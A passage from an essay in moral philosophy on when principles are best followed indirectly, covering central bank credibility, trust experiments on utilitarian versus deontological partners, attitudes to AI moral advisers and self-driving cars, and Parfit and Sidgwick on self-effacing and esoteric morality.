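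In a simple version, workers and employers agree on wages for the coming year according to the inflation they expect. Inflation is harmful in itself. But if it turns out higher than expected, wages buy less than everyone had planned, labour is cheaper for employers, and they take on more workers. The model assumes that this is a benefit because employment would otherwise be too low. If *x* is actual inflation and *e* is expected inflation, the loss to society is

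*x*²/2 − 4(*x* − *e*).

The central bank chooses *x* after wages are settled, when it can no longer affect *e*. A small increase in inflation adds harm at the rate *x* and benefits at the rate 4, so the bank keeps raising inflation until *x* = 4. But the public can do this calculation too, so people expect inflation of 4 and set wages to match. There is then no surprise and no extra employment, only the harm from inflation, which is 4²/2, or 8. If the public could count on zero inflation and the bank delivered it, the loss would be 0.

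| Loss to society | Bank chooses 0 | Bank chooses 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Public expects 0 | 0 | −8 |
| Public expects 4 | 16 | 8 |

Whatever the public expects, the loss is 8 lower with inflation of 4 than with inflation of 0. (A negative loss is a gain.) A bank that decides after wages are settled will therefore always prefer 4 to 0, and society loses 8 every year when it could have lost nothing. Announcing a policy of zero inflation does not help, for the same reason that the stranded driver's promise does not. The bank's forecasts are correct, and it is trying to minimise the same loss as society.

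Concern for its reputation may keep the bank from creating surprise inflation. Suppose that after one surprise, people expect inflation of 4 for the next two years. The bank gains 8 once, then suffers an avoidable loss of 8 in each of those two years. Unless it cares much less about the future than about the present, its best choice is to keep inflation at zero, even if it judges each decision separately. The temptation also disappears if the bank does not want to raise employment in this way. The model therefore gives a reason to bind a bank only when the bank is tempted and its fear of losing its reputation is too weak to stop it.

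### Rogoff's conservative banker

In 1985 Kenneth Rogoff proposed that society could do better by appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does. Suppose the banker gives the harm from inflation four times its true weight, and so tries to minimise

4 × *x*²/2 − 4(*x* − *e*).

For this banker, increasing inflation adds harm at the rate 4*x*, which reaches 4 when *x* = 1. The public expects inflation of 1 and gets it. By society's own standard, the loss is 1²/2, or 0.5, compared with 8 under a banker who shares society's values. Society is better off with this banker, even though the banker weighs the costs and benefits wrongly by that standard in every decision.

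On these figures, a banker who gave inflation a hundred times its true weight would do even better, reducing the loss to 0.0008. But the calculation assumes that every year is the same. Suppose instead that surprise inflation is worth 6 per unit in a slump and 2 in a good year, and that the two are equally likely, so the average is still 4. The bank learns which it faces only after wages are settled. A banker who always delivers zero inflation produces a loss of 0. The banker who gives inflation four times its true weight chooses 1.5 in slumps and 0.5 in good years, which helps employment when help is most valuable. The average loss is then −0.375, slightly better than with zero inflation. The best weight in this example is five times the true one, with an average loss of −0.4. Beyond that, the bank gives up more in flexibility than it gains in credibility.

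An ideal rule would do better than any of these bankers. It would set inflation at 2 in slumps and −2 in good years, so that people expected zero on average, and its average loss would be −2. But in a good year, the bank is tempted to call it a slump. People will not trust the rule unless they can check which kind of year it is. So an exception may need conditions that outsiders can observe, even if the bank can always tell the two kinds of year apart.

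Carl Walsh suggested in 1995 that the government could instead penalise the central banker in proportion to inflation. In this model, a penalty of 4 per unit of inflation exactly cancels the average temptation, and a banker who otherwise shares society's values then follows the ideal rule without being told to. The penalty plays the same role as a watch left as a deposit. It works if the government will impose it. But a government that would enjoy the extra employment has a motive to waive the penalty, just as it has a motive to replace a strict banker before an election, and the public may foresee that too.

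### Whom people trust

All these arguments assume that people treat an agent differently depending on how the agent makes decisions. In a conversation with the neuroscientist Molly Crockett, published by Edge as *Inferring Trustworthiness From Moral Decision Making*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman says that if he takes a consequentialist position, others cannot trust him, because he might at some point decide to break the rule when dealing with them.

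Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016), in *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, tested whether people do react this way. Their participants read about a runaway trolley that will kill five workers unless someone pushes a large stranger off a footbridge into its path. They then learned that another person had either approved of pushing the stranger, on the grounds that it is better to save five lives than one, or rejected it, on the grounds that killing is wrong even when it has good consequences. Afterward, the participants played a trust game, in which one player sends some money to another, the experimenters multiply it, and the recipient decides how much to send back.

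In a version with real money, 144 Americans each played with one kind of partner. They sent 59 per cent of their money to partners who had rejected the killing and 40 per cent to those who had approved of it. Given a choice, 74 per cent preferred a partner who had rejected it. Participants who themselves approved of pushing the stranger showed no clear preference between the two kinds of partner, so disagreement alone does not seem to explain the overall preference.

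But the results changed with the dilemma. In the "switch" case, someone can divert the trolley onto another track, where it will kill one worker instead of five. In a larger experiment with 740 participants, 70 per cent of those who read the footbridge case preferred the partner who refused to kill, but 64 per cent of those who read the switch case preferred the partner who would divert the trolley. In another experiment, a wounded soldier begs his commander not to leave him for the enemy to torture to death, and the commander can prevent this only by killing him. The 145 participants sent 64 per cent of their money to partners who approved of killing him and 51 per cent to partners who said that killing is just wrong.

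Everett and colleagues interpret these results as a preference for people who respect others and honour obligations to them, rather than for people who never break a rule. If that is right, a trustworthy agent can still weigh consequences, but she must be unwilling to sacrifice the person she is dealing with whenever doing so would have better consequences. The soldier experiment is weak evidence for this, though, because the partner who approved of the killing justified it as reducing suffering, which is also a reason a consequentialist would give.

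Predictability may also matter, as it would to the driver in the desert. Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian and distrust utilitarian moral advisors*, describe the evidence as mixed. Some of the research they review found that people saw utilitarians as less predictable and less moral than those who refused to do harm, and that the difference disappeared when the utilitarians seemed more predictable. If predictability does matter, people might trust an agent with a known policy of sacrificing one person in carefully defined circumstances more than an agent who decides afresh each time.

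People also look for different qualities in different roles, so there may be no single disposition that everyone trusts. Participants in *The Effects of Social Perception on Moral Judgment* associated refusals to do harm with warmth and utilitarian judgments with competence. *The costs of being consequentialist* (Everett, 2018) separated willingness to harm one person for the sake of many from equal concern for everyone's well-being, because consequentialism involves both and people may react to them differently. Other research has found that people prefer a friend or spouse who would help a relative instead of volunteering for a good cause, but prefer a more impartial person as a political leader.

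The basic footbridge result has held up in several later studies. FORRT's *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, lists one replication, from 2017, and records it as successful. Myers and Everett also cite a study in 22 countries that found less trust in people who endorsed utilitarian sacrifices.

Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets (2023) found a different pattern in *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians*, which tested 32 variations of a single dilemma. In each, a gas leak threatens patients in a military hospital, and a doctor can save them by letting the gas reach one soldier instead. The study recruited 1,400 people, of whom 930 passed its checks, and asked how much of a 10-credit stake they would give to partners who had favoured or opposed harming the soldier. Participants who favoured it gave about 2.7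 credits more to partners who agreed with them than to partners who disagreed, while for participants who opposed it the difference was about 1.5 credits. Most participants favoured harming the soldier, the utilitarian choice, so utilitarian partners received more overall.

Bostyn and colleagues acknowledge that their main study used only one scenario, though they found the same pattern in a pilot study with the footbridge case. The choices about these partners also did not affect anyone's pay, since the researchers calculated bonuses from a separate game with an anonymous partner. Even so, their results count against the idea that people generally prefer partners who refuse to calculate. Many people may want a partner who would reach the same verdict they would. A driver who shares the stranded doctor's principles might therefore trust her *because* she would break some promises, provided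 the driver is confident of not being harmed when she does.

### Whether the trusted people behave better

The doctor gains from being trustworthy only if her disposition affects how drivers judge her. The experiments measured reactions to a verdict about a hypothetical trolley case, and a verdict is much easier to adopt than a disposition. Capraro, Sippel and colleagues (2018), in *People making deontological judgments in the Trapdoor dilemma...*, compared trust with actual conduct. They used a variant of the footbridge case in which the stranger falls through a trapdoor. Participants placed more trust in people who rejected the sacrifice. But when 72 people took the trusted role and decided how much money to return, those who rejected the sacrifice gave back 33.2 per cent and those who approved of it gave back 34.4 per cent.

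A second experiment examined simple gifts. Participants guessed that people who rejected the sacrifice would give away 30 per cent of a small sum and that people who approved of it would give 24 per cent. Those who rejected it gave 22 per cent, and those who approved gave 24 per cent. Only 72 people returned money in the first experiment and 146 made gifts in the second, so moderate differences could have gone undetected. The stakes were also low, as each pair of players started with only 20 cents between them. Capraro and colleagues also mention a study in which people who refused to do harm were more cooperative in a hypothetical group game. Together, these results suggest that someone's verdict on a trolley problem is, at best, an unreliable guide to how they will treat a stranger's money.

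A driver who relied on such verdicts might then be right only half the time about who would pay. At 50 per cent accuracy, the trustworthy doctor's expected result is 450 units and the unbound doctor's is 500. Suppose instead that the chance of a lift equals the share of money people sent in the experiment with real stakes. That share was 59 per cent for someone who rejects the killing and 40 per cent for someone who approves of it. An unbound doctor who speaks frankly can then expect 400 units, and a trustworthy doctor who rejects the killing can expect 531. An unbound doctor who claims that killing is always wrong can expect 590, because she gets the extra lifts and keeps the fare. Research reviewed by Myers and Everett suggests that people do adjust what they say, rejecting utilitarian sacrifices to appear warmer and more moral.

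So the experiments give an agent a reason to profess certain principles, but much less reason to hold them. Capraro and colleagues note that if the signal is unreliable, partners should eventually learn to ignore it. Outside the laboratory, partners have better evidence, including what someone did last time and what mutual friends say. Parfit's argument concerns people who can read each other's dispositions from such evidence, and experiments that pair strangers for a single game can't show how well people do this.

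### Artificial advisers and self-driving cars

People also react to the way machines decide. Myers and Everett ran four studies, with 2,604 participants, on how people see artificial moral advisers, systems designed to help humans make ethical decisions. In the first, 1,008 people in Britain each considered either human or artificial advisers who gave utilitarian or non-utilitarian advice about sacrificial dilemmas. Across the studies, people trusted the artificial advisers less than the human ones and were especially averse to advisers of either kind who gave utilitarian advice. They also expected machines to be utilitarian. Even participants who agreed with an artificial adviser's decision thought they were more likely to disagree with it in future than with a human adviser. Like the stranger in the desert, they were judging how the adviser would go on deciding.

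Other studies found more favorable views of utilitarian machines. PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* describes a study in which people found a warm chatbot more trustworthy when the stakes were low. When the stakes were high, they attributed more moral agency to one that sounded competent, particularly if it recommended a utilitarian choice. Myers and Everett also mention an experiment on a self-driving car in a dilemma like the switch case, in which people trusted the utilitarian choice more, whether a human or a machine made it.

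People can approve of how a car makes moral decisions without wanting to ride in it. In six online surveys for *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016), Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan asked Americans about cars that would sacrifice their own passengers to save a larger number of pedestrians. In one survey of 182 people, 76 per cent thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Participants wanted other people to buy such cars, but would rather ride in one that protected its passengers. They also disliked the idea of a law requiring this sacrifice, and said they would be less willing to buy a car under such a law.

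A manufacturer that wants to save as many lives as possible therefore has to consider who will buy its cars. Imagine that human driving kills 100 people a year for every million cars. A self-driving car that protects its passengers would reduce this to 20, because it avoids most crashes. One that sacrifices its passengers when that saves more people would reduce it to 19, since such choices are rare. If 60 per cent of drivers switched to the protective car, there would be 52 deaths per million cars. If only 20 per cent switched to the other, there would be about 84. Although the second car makes the better choice in every emergency, selling it would lead to more deaths unless at least 59.3 per cent of drivers would buy it, almost as many as would buy the protective car. Bonnefon and his co-authors similarly warned that a law requiring cars to minimise deaths could lead to more deaths by delaying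 the adoption of safer vehicles.

The size of this effect is uncertain. Capraro and colleagues cite research suggesting that people make more utilitarian choices when a description makes the consequences easier to see, which could explain the gap between what participants approved of and what they said they would buy. The participants also weren't spending money on a car. Buyers might pay little attention to how a car would behave in an emergency that almost none of them will ever face, and focus more on its price and overall safety record. If so, the manufacturer could sell the car that saves the most lives in every emergency and lose few customers.

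## Whether a principle fails when it recommends another way of deciding

The rescue crew saves more people by following a rule than by looking for the better site, and the stranded doctor helps more patients if she is someone who pays her debts even when the money would do more good elsewhere. Some critics think that facts like these count against the principle itself. Their argument has three premises:

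1. If people try to achieve the aims that a theory gives them, or are disposed always to do so, they will achieve those aims less well.
2. If that is so, the theory implies that they should not be guided by it.
3. A theory that implies this fails by its own standard.

Trying to follow a moral theory may backfire for some people and not for others, because the result depends on how people think and how others treat them. If it does backfire, any theory that applies to the choice of motives, as consequentialism does, will recommend another way of deciding. The controversial claim is that a theory fails if it recommends another way of deciding.

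### Indirect self-defeat

Parfit calls a theory *indirectly individually self-defeating* when someone who tries to achieve the aims it gives him will achieve them less well on the whole. It is *indirectly collectively self-defeating* when this is true of several people who all try.

In one of Derek Parfit's examples, Kate is a writer who believes that whatever makes her happiest is best for her. Her strongest desire is to write good books, and she often works until she collapses and becomes depressed. If she worked less hard, her books would be slightly worse and she would be happier. But perhaps she would stop overworking only if she cared much less about her books, and then writing would bore her. In that case, she is better off keeping her strong desire, even though it regularly makes her act against her own interests.

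The collective case concerns "pure do-gooders", people who are disposed always to try to make outcomes as good as possible. Most happiness comes from acting on strong desires, such as love for particular people or the wish to do one's work well. Pure do-gooders would seldom act on these desires, so a world full of them might contain much less happiness, even if each always chose the best act available. Parfit compares this world with one in which people had other possible motives. He does not claim that the do-gooders' world would be worse than the present one. A single do-gooder might well improve the present world, since most other people will not change and much suffering is easy to prevent.

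He thinks consequentialism is probably collectively self-defeating in this way, but denies that it therefore fails in its own terms. The bad effects come from a disposition, and consequentialism implies that people should get rid of that disposition if they can. Similarly, if a patient dies after refusing a doctor's advice to move to a healthier climate, the advice is not to blame.

The reply would not work if the harm came from people doing what the theory required. Chappell (2021), in *Parfit's Ethics*, discusses such a case, in which two parents cannot communicate. Each can either give her own child a benefit or enable the other parent to give the other child a larger one. If both put their own child first, as common-sense morality requires, both children end up with less than if neither had. Parfit calls this *direct* collective self-defeat and thinks it shows that common-sense morality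 needs revising.

Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?*, doubts that even direct self-defeat is a failure. He imagines a doctor who does her best for the patient in front of her, although she foresees that this will prevent her from earning the money for equipment that would help later patients more. Her aim is to treat this patient well, not to maximise the good treatment she gives over her career. She already knows that acting on principle might have bad results, so pointing them out does not show that her view fails by its own standard. A consequentialist cannot use this defence, because consequentialism is about results.

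### People who cannot change

Sometimes people cannot adopt the way of deciding that a principle recommends. Suppose that everyone believes consequentialism and has become a pure do-gooder because of it, and that nobody can change either the belief or the disposition. Believing the theory then makes the outcome worse, and nobody can follow a recommendation to decide differently.

Parfit answers with a story about Satan, who knows which moral theory is best and arranges for belief in it to have effects that are bad by the theory's own standard. If the best theory forbids deceit, coercion and injustice, people who believe it will become more deceitful, coercive and unjust, despite their intentions. This would show that people were unlucky in the world they lived in, not that deceit was permissible. Parfit suggests that if human psychology had similar effects, that would also be a depressing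 fact about reality and no objection to the theory.

The story does show that a theory can be correct even though believing it does harm. Adams raises a different problem, for the view that it is rational to do whatever is best for oneself. In Parfit's version of this view, dispositions as well as acts can be more or less rational, and the most rational disposition is never to do what one believes will be worse for oneself. Suppose this disposition makes someone worse off, and she tries to lose it, as she should according to the theory, but cannot. By the theory's standard, she is still as rational as a person can be. Adams asks why that is not a failure in a theory of rationality, and suspects that Parfit would reply that only the results of the recommended acts matter. He thinks this reply needs an argument, because people also judge one another's desires and characters.

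Consequentialism is less exposed to this criticism. In Parfit's version, the best motives are whichever ones would have the best effects, so a disposition to do good is not rated best if it is harmful. But one may still think the pure do-gooder's motives are right in some way, since they are directed at the right things. Chappell allows for this by judging motives by their aims as well as their effects. He imagines a demon who will torture everyone forever unless one person takes a pill that makes her want others to suffer. Her new desire is good to have, because it saves the world, but it is also malicious. Chappell agrees with Parfit that achieving moral aims matters more than having attitudes that fit them, but thinks a theory should allow for both judgements.

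Adams also questions Parfit's claim that when people fail because they misjudge their own interests, the fault is theirs. A moral code might guide people to their own good more reliably than their own judgement does. They could follow the code for that reason, but at the decisive moments they might be psychologically unable to believe that following it was better for them. The tempted agent who overrates the clarity of the present case has this problem. Adams thinks it may be a serious criticism of a theory that its followers cannot bring themselves to take the advice it supports. It is certainly a reason to teach them something else, so perhaps they should stop believing the theory.

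### Theories that recommend disbelief in themselves

On some versions of consequentialism, stealing is bad only when it makes the outcome worse. But the outcome might be better if everyone believed that stealing was wrong in itself and felt remorse about it. If the same were true of enough other kinds of act, consequentialism would imply that people ought to believe some other moral theory. Parfit calls a theory with this implication *self-effacing*. He expects the replacement to resemble common-sense morality but demand much more of the rich, perhaps a quarter or half of their incomes.

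People cannot easily adopt a belief just because it would be useful, so getting everyone to do so would require drastic methods. Parfit mentions hypnotising everyone and bringing up the next generation differently. People would also have to forget why they had done this and hide the evidence from historians.

Parfit argues that none of this would show that consequentialism was false. If we pretend that theories have aims, he says, their aim is to be true, not to be believed. Bernard Williams had objected that a theory nobody believed would no longer affect how people thought. Parfit replies that the new beliefs, and the good they did, would be lasting effects of people's earlier belief in consequentialism.

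Chappell argues for the same conclusion. Any sane moral theory implies that people should prevent a disaster when enough is at stake, and a demon could threaten to cause one unless they abandoned the theory. So any sane theory could become self-effacing, and presumably one of the sane theories is correct. Chappell adds that a true moral theory is true in all circumstances, so a theory that is self-effacing is no less likely to be true than one that only could be.

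Parfit doubted that consequentialism would ever recommend its own complete disappearance, because nobody would then be left to notice if the replacement stopped working. Suppose the new morality improves the world by 1 unit a year, but each year there is a 2 per cent chance of some change, such as a new weapon, after which the morality makes the world worse by 10 units a year. After five years, the chance that nothing has changed is about 90 per cent, and the expected effect for that year is slightly negative, at 0.904 × 1 − 0.096 × 10, or about −0.06. A society that could detect the change and revise its morality would avoid most of this loss. Parfit therefore suggested that a few people should go on believing consequentialism and keep convincing proof that everyone else had been deceived, which they would publish only if the common morality became disastrous.

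### Whether moral principles have to be public

John Rawls held that an acceptable moral theory must meet a *publicity condition*: everyone ought to accept the theory and acknowledge it openly to each other. A self-effacing theory cannot meet this condition. Parfit thought the condition made sense only for people who see morality as something societies construct. He saw no reason why a true moral claim should also be fit to announce, if moral claims can simply be true.

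Adams denies that the condition depends on any such view. A claim in nuclear physics can be true even if publishing it would be dangerous, because the claim is not about whether to publish it. But Adams suggests that when people call a type of conduct morally wrong, they partly mean that people ought in general to discourage it publicly as wrong. It may be an objective truth that people ought to do so. He allows that lying about morality may occasionally be right, but he thinks nobody can consistently affirm something as a *moral* principle while denying that people ought in general to teach it. He concludes that if consequentialism is self-effacing, that is a reason to think it is not really a theory of right and wrong.

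A consequentialist could accept this conclusion, give up the word "wrong", and call her view a theory of what people have most reason to do. Her view would still conflict with the public morality in all the same cases. Adams's argument is therefore a stronger objection to the claim that consequentialism explains what people ordinarily mean by moral wrongness than to the claim that people should act on consequentialism.

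Chappell's demon example counts against the strictest form of the publicity condition, since a demon could make any sane theory unfit to announce. But Adams's phrase "in general" leaves room for a weaker condition, which requires only that people could openly teach the principle in ordinary circumstances. Eggleston (2013), in *Rejecting the Publicity Condition*, distinguishes three versions of the condition and argues that the usual arguments for them fail. In 2016, near the end of his life, Parfit seemed to waver, suggesting that if act consequentialism is self-effacing, this could count indirectly in favour of a different moral view. Chappell finds this deeply puzzling, because Parfit gave no reason for it and had argued the opposite so well in 1984.

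A theory can also be unsuitable for some people and not others. Cholbi (2020), in *What's Wrong with Esoteric Morality*, calls a theory *esoteric* if its truth would give some individuals sufficient reason not to embrace it. Embracing a theory means both believing it and relying on it in deliberation. Taken literally, the definition covers a surgeon who believes that saving lives is all that matters but uses a checklist to decide, because she believes the theory without relying on it. Her case isn't sinister, because she knows why she uses the checklist and can tell her patients. People object more strongly when some of them know the reasons for a rule and hide those reasons from everyone else.

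### Sidgwick's secret

Sidgwick accepted that utilitarianism could require such concealment. He saw that it might be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do openly, or even to recommend in private. As Hooker explains in *Publicity in morality*, this kind of consequentialism assesses acts of recommending, blaming and punishing by their consequences, like any other acts. Suppose an official quietly waives a fee that would ruin a family. The family gains a great deal and the public loses little if nobody finds out, but if he announces what he did, thousands of people may ask for the same treatment. Waiving the fee and recommending that officials waive fees are separate acts with different results, so the first may be right and the second wrong.

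Sidgwick then concluded that "the doctrine that esoteric morality is expedient should itself be kept esoteric", although he published this conclusion himself. Williams called the position "Government House" utilitarianism because it treats most people as a colonial governor treated the people he ruled. Parfit agrees that nobody can welcome Sidgwick's conclusion, but notes that Sidgwick regretted it too and did not think regret was a reason to doubt it.

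In *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010), Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defend Sidgwick, arguing that his view explains how a person can be right to accept consequentialism while disapproving of some of its implications. Disapproving of officials who bend the rules is useful because it stops other officials from doing so. It may therefore be good to have this attitude, and even to encourage it, although a particular official did nothing wrong. This explanation removes one piece of evidence against consequentialism, but it does not independently support the theory, since a consequentialist could use it to dismiss almost any useful moral intuition. According to Hooker, de Lazari-Radek and Singer also accept that there are strong consequentialist reasons for openness in most circumstances.

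One difficulty is deciding who may know the secret. *Konsekwencjalizm i tajemnica* (2013), a Polish version of the article, begins with Sidgwick's distinction between "enlightened utilitarians", who can live by refined and complicated rules that allow exceptions, and the rest of society. But people have to judge for themselves whether they are enlightened. Suppose that one person in twenty can handle the exceptions and knows it, and that one in five of the others wrongly thinks he can. Out of 100 people, 5 will rightly count themselves among the enlightened and 19 will do so by mistake, so almost four-fifths of those who allow themselves the exceptions should not. Secrecy removes a check on such people, because others can no longer tell them that they are mistaken.

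Another difficulty is that secrets get out. Suppose 50 people share a secret, and each has a 1 per cent chance of revealing it in any year. The chance it survives the first year is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 per cent, and the chance it lasts ten years is under 1 per cent. A single official who waives one fee might reasonably expect to keep it secret, but a class of people with its own moral code should expect to be found out. Parfit's guardians are in a better position than Sidgwick's enlightened utilitarians, because what they know gives them no special permissions and they plan to publish it if things go wrong.

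Suspicion can do damage even when nobody has lied. In *Singer and the Noble Lie*, the economist Bryan Caplan observes that Singer once held that people were morally obliged to give far more than most do, but later proposed a public target of roughly 10 per cent of income. Caplan suspects that Singer still believes in the stricter obligation and conceals it because it puts people off. Caplan took the article on secrecy as strong confirmation, and in *Singer's Noble Lie Revisited* he found further confirmation in Singer's interview with the podcaster Joe Walker.

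The evidence is weaker than Caplan thinks. Asking for less can raise more money. If 300 households out of 1,000 would give a tenth of their income when asked for a tenth, but only 40 would give half when asked for half, the smaller request raises the equivalent of 30 household incomes and the larger one 20. Someone who asks for a tenth for this reason, and says so, deceives nobody. But a philosopher who has defended useful deception in print will find it hard to convince a suspicious reader that he has changed his mind. Readers may also discount his sincere advice, which is one reason not to defend secrecy.

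Consequentialists may also be mistaken about what they need to hide. Voiron and Puumala (2025), in *Climate Esoteric Morality and the Problem of Inconsequentialism*, ask whether Sidgwick's idea could help with climate change. Act consequentialism seems not to condemn one person's emissions if they are neither necessary nor sufficient for any harm, yet it would be disastrous if everyone felt free to pollute. An esoteric solution would be to teach that each person's pollution is wrong and keep quiet about the theory. But as Chappell points out, if the total harm from many similar contributions exceeds the total benefit, the average contribution does more harm than good in expectation, so a consequentialist can usually tell people truthfully that their emissions matter.

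### Naive and prudent utilitarians

Chappell, who defends utilitarianism, thinks that self-effacement is conceptually possible but has little relevance to the real world. In his view, people who think otherwise confuse utilitarianism with a crude way of applying it. A *naive* utilitarian acts on a first estimate of the obvious consequences. A *prudent* one knows how often such estimates go wrong, especially when they favour violating somebody's rights, and so relies on established rules as a better guide to what will do most good. He compares her to an archer who seems to be aiming at something else because she is allowing for the wind, but who is still trying to hit the target.

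The prudent utilitarian also counts harms that the naive one leaves out. J. L. Mackie mentioned that even a justified exception can become a precedent for unjustified ones that look similar. Chappell adds damage to the reputation of utilitarian ethics. He considers this damage serious because he thinks each person who follows utilitarian ethics competently could save many lives.

The size of the stakes matters less than some critics have suggested. They reply that caution of this sort will give way when the stakes are high enough, so a utilitarian should be willing to steal to fund a donation to prevent human extinction if its expected value is astronomical. Suppose that exposure would harm the cause, through lost donors and allies, ten times as much as the theft would help it. The thief, like the agent who was tempted to lie, then needs a better than 91 per cent chance of success. That figure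 stays the same if the cause is a million times more important, because the possible gain and the possible loss both grow by the same factor.

But the harm to the victims does not grow in this way. It is negligible next to an astronomical benefit, so the prudent utilitarian's case against the theft depends almost entirely on whether the theft would harm the cause. Chappell is confident that it would. His confidence seems reasonable for large-scale fraud, which is hard to hide, but less so for a small theft that nobody is likely to notice.

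The archer comparison suits an agent whose estimates are biased, because she can keep her aim and correct her method. It fits the man in the desert less well. The passing driver refused him because of his disposition, not his judgement, so better aim would not have helped him. Chappell recognises another type of agent who can deal with this problem, the "sophisticated" utilitarian, which he credits to the philosopher Peter Railton. She believes the theory but has whatever motives she expects to be for the best, including a commitment to keep promises for their own sake. Since she still believes utilitarianism, the theory is not self-effacing in her case.

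Whether people can combine this belief with such motives is an empirical question, and Chappell gives reasons for optimism rather than evidence about how utilitarians behave. It is mildly encouraging that, in some experiments, people who approved of sacrificing one person returned as much money as those who refused. But those experiments were small and tested reactions to a dilemma rather than belief in a theory.

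### Adopting the theory with the best effects

If a useful moral theory and a true one can differ, one response is to choose which theory to adopt by its usefulness. Nilekani (2022), in *Second order consequentialism*, proposes that people adopt and internalise the set of moral principles whose adoption would have the best long-run consequences. These principles form a first-order theory, which people use to decide how to act. The second-order theory serves to justify the first-order theory and does not apply to acts at all.

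Nilekani separates the two levels more sharply than Hare did, and unlike Hooker, he does not assume that the best first-order theory will be a set of rules. People might even do best with one theory for dealing with friends and another for strangers, or with different standards for small decisions and catastrophes. He thinks this approach can settle how much morality should demand, by asking which level of demand would do the most good if people accepted it. He would choose standards of blame in the same way.

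Nilekani's test concerns the adoption of a morality, not perfect obedience to it. Suppose that one morality would produce 100 units of good if everybody followed it perfectly, but only 60 once parents and schools had tried to teach it to children. Another would produce 90 if followed perfectly and 75 when taught. The second is better by Nilekani's test, although the first would be better if everybody obeyed perfectly. Adams makes a similar distinction between the effects of publicly adopting a moral theory and the effects of everyone complying with it.

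Nilekani claims that second-order theories adapt more easily to new information, because people can replace a first-order theory that no longer works well. They can do that only if they remember why they adopted it. Yet some of the benefits may depend on their forgetting this, if Hare's critics were right that people feel less guilt about breaking rules they regard as guidelines. The more completely people internalise the first-order theory, the closer they come to the society Parfit warned about, which can no longer tell when its morality has become dangerous.

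An act consequentialist can agree with Nilekani about which principles to teach, because teaching is an act and she wants its results to be as good as possible. They disagree when someone knows that breaking an adopted principle would do more good, even after counting the effects on his own character and on other people's trust. The act consequentialist thinks he ought to break it. To justify disagreeing, Nilekani needs more than the claim that the principle is the best one to adopt, since a principle can be worth adopting without being true.

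## Acts that are wrong though the agent decides as the principle recommends

Suppose someone has the motives that act consequentialism recommends, and on some occasion they lead her to do less good than she could. The act was not the best one available, so the theory implies that it was wrong. Yet it came from motives that the same theory told her to have. Parfit thinks that a consequentialist should accept both points: the act is wrong, and the person who does it is not to blame. He calls this *blameless wrongdoing*. (Other philosophers hold that a good enough disposition or rule makes the act itself rational or right, which would leave nothing to excuse.)

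### Clare's defence

In Parfit's main example, Clare can either give her child some benefit or give an unfortunate stranger a much greater one. She loves her child, so she benefits him. As a consequentialist, she may count a parent's care as good in itself, but she still believes that she has made the outcome worse and therefore acted wrongly. Nobody forced her, and she would have helped the stranger if her wish to avoid wrongdoing had been stronger than her wish to benefit her child.

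People who freely do what they believe to be wrong are usually open to serious criticism. Clare's defence has four steps:

1. Strong love for one's children belongs to most of the best sets of motives that people can have.
2. This love cannot switch off whenever somebody else needs help more.
3. It would therefore be wrong for Clare to rid herself of it, because the loss would make the outcome worse on the whole.
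4. A person who acts on a motive that it would be wrong for her to lose does not deserve blame for doing so.

Clare adds that she should not feel remorse, or even intend to avoid such acts in future.

Parfit describes a better kind of love than hers, one that would switch off whenever other people's lives were at stake. Because such emergencies are rare, parents who loved this way could treat their children much as they do now, and more people would survive. He sets this love aside because human beings cannot control their deepest feelings so precisely.

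The defence therefore depends on which motives count as possible. Suppose that ordinary love is worth 950 units of good, love that switches off is worth 1,000, and strict impartiality is worth 700. If every imaginable motive counts, neither Clare nor any other parent has the best motives. If we count only motives that a person could adopt immediately, nearly everyone already has the best motives available, including a cruel man who cannot immediately become kind. Parfit counts motives that are causally possible, including those a person could acquire slowly, so the cruel man has no excuse if he could have become kinder over several years. Ord suggests using a wider range of possibilities for some questions than for others. We can sensibly ask what the best superpower would be, but not which superpower somebody ought to have. Similarly, love that switches off may be the best kind imaginable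 even though nobody ought to have it.

Parfit then turns to a case with higher stakes, the Imagined Case, in which Clare can save either her child's life or the lives of several strangers, and she saves her child. Suppose there are four strangers, each life is worth 1,000 units, and her love adds a total of 500 units to her own life and her child's. Her choice loses 3,000 units on balance, six times what her love added. As things turned out, it would have been better if she had never loved her child, so the first step of her defence fails if we judge her motives by their actual effects.

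Clare answers that she had no reason to expect such a choice. If the chance of facing it was 1 in 100,000, the expected loss from her love was only 0.03 units, against a gain of 500. It was subjectively right to let herself love her child, and would have been subjectively wrong to try to stop. Once she saw the strangers in danger, she could not have stopped in time to save them, because changing such a deep motive takes a long time. Losing her love after they died would only have made things worse.

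This excuses her for having the love, but less clearly for acting on it. She knew nothing about the strangers while her love grew, but when she goes to save her child she knows four people will die. Whether she deserves blame for that depends partly on whether she could have done anything else.

### Whether Clare could have acted otherwise

A surgeon who gives the best possible treatment cannot avoid causing some pain. Parfit considers the objection that Clare's case is different because the harm came from a separate, voluntary act that she could have avoided. She replies that she could have avoided it only if her motives had been different. Given her actual motives, and assuming that people's motives determine what they do, it was causally impossible for her to help the stranger.

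That reply seems to conflict with the principle that "ought" implies "can". If Clare could not have helped the stranger, it seems false that she ought to have done so, and then she did nothing wrong. Parfit answers that an act is impossible in the relevant sense only if the person could not have done it *whatever* her motives had been. Clare could not have reached the stranger by flapping her arms, but she could have helped him if she had wanted to enough. If motives determine acts, we need something like this reading, since otherwise nobody could ever have acted better than they did. If motives do not determine acts, Clare can say instead that helping the stranger was very hard, and that it would be wrong to make it easier by changing her motives. She would then be bad "only in a very weak sense".

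A more serious version of the objection concerns Clare's whole life. If she were a pure do-gooder, her ordinary acts would never be wrong, but she would be wrong to remain one, because that disposition has worse effects. If she has the best motives, she will sometimes put her child first when she should not. Either way, she will act wrongly at some point. Even if she could avoid any particular wrong act by an effort of will, she would almost certainly not avoid them all. If she could act against her love nine times out of ten and faced 50 such choices, her chance of getting every one right would be 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent.

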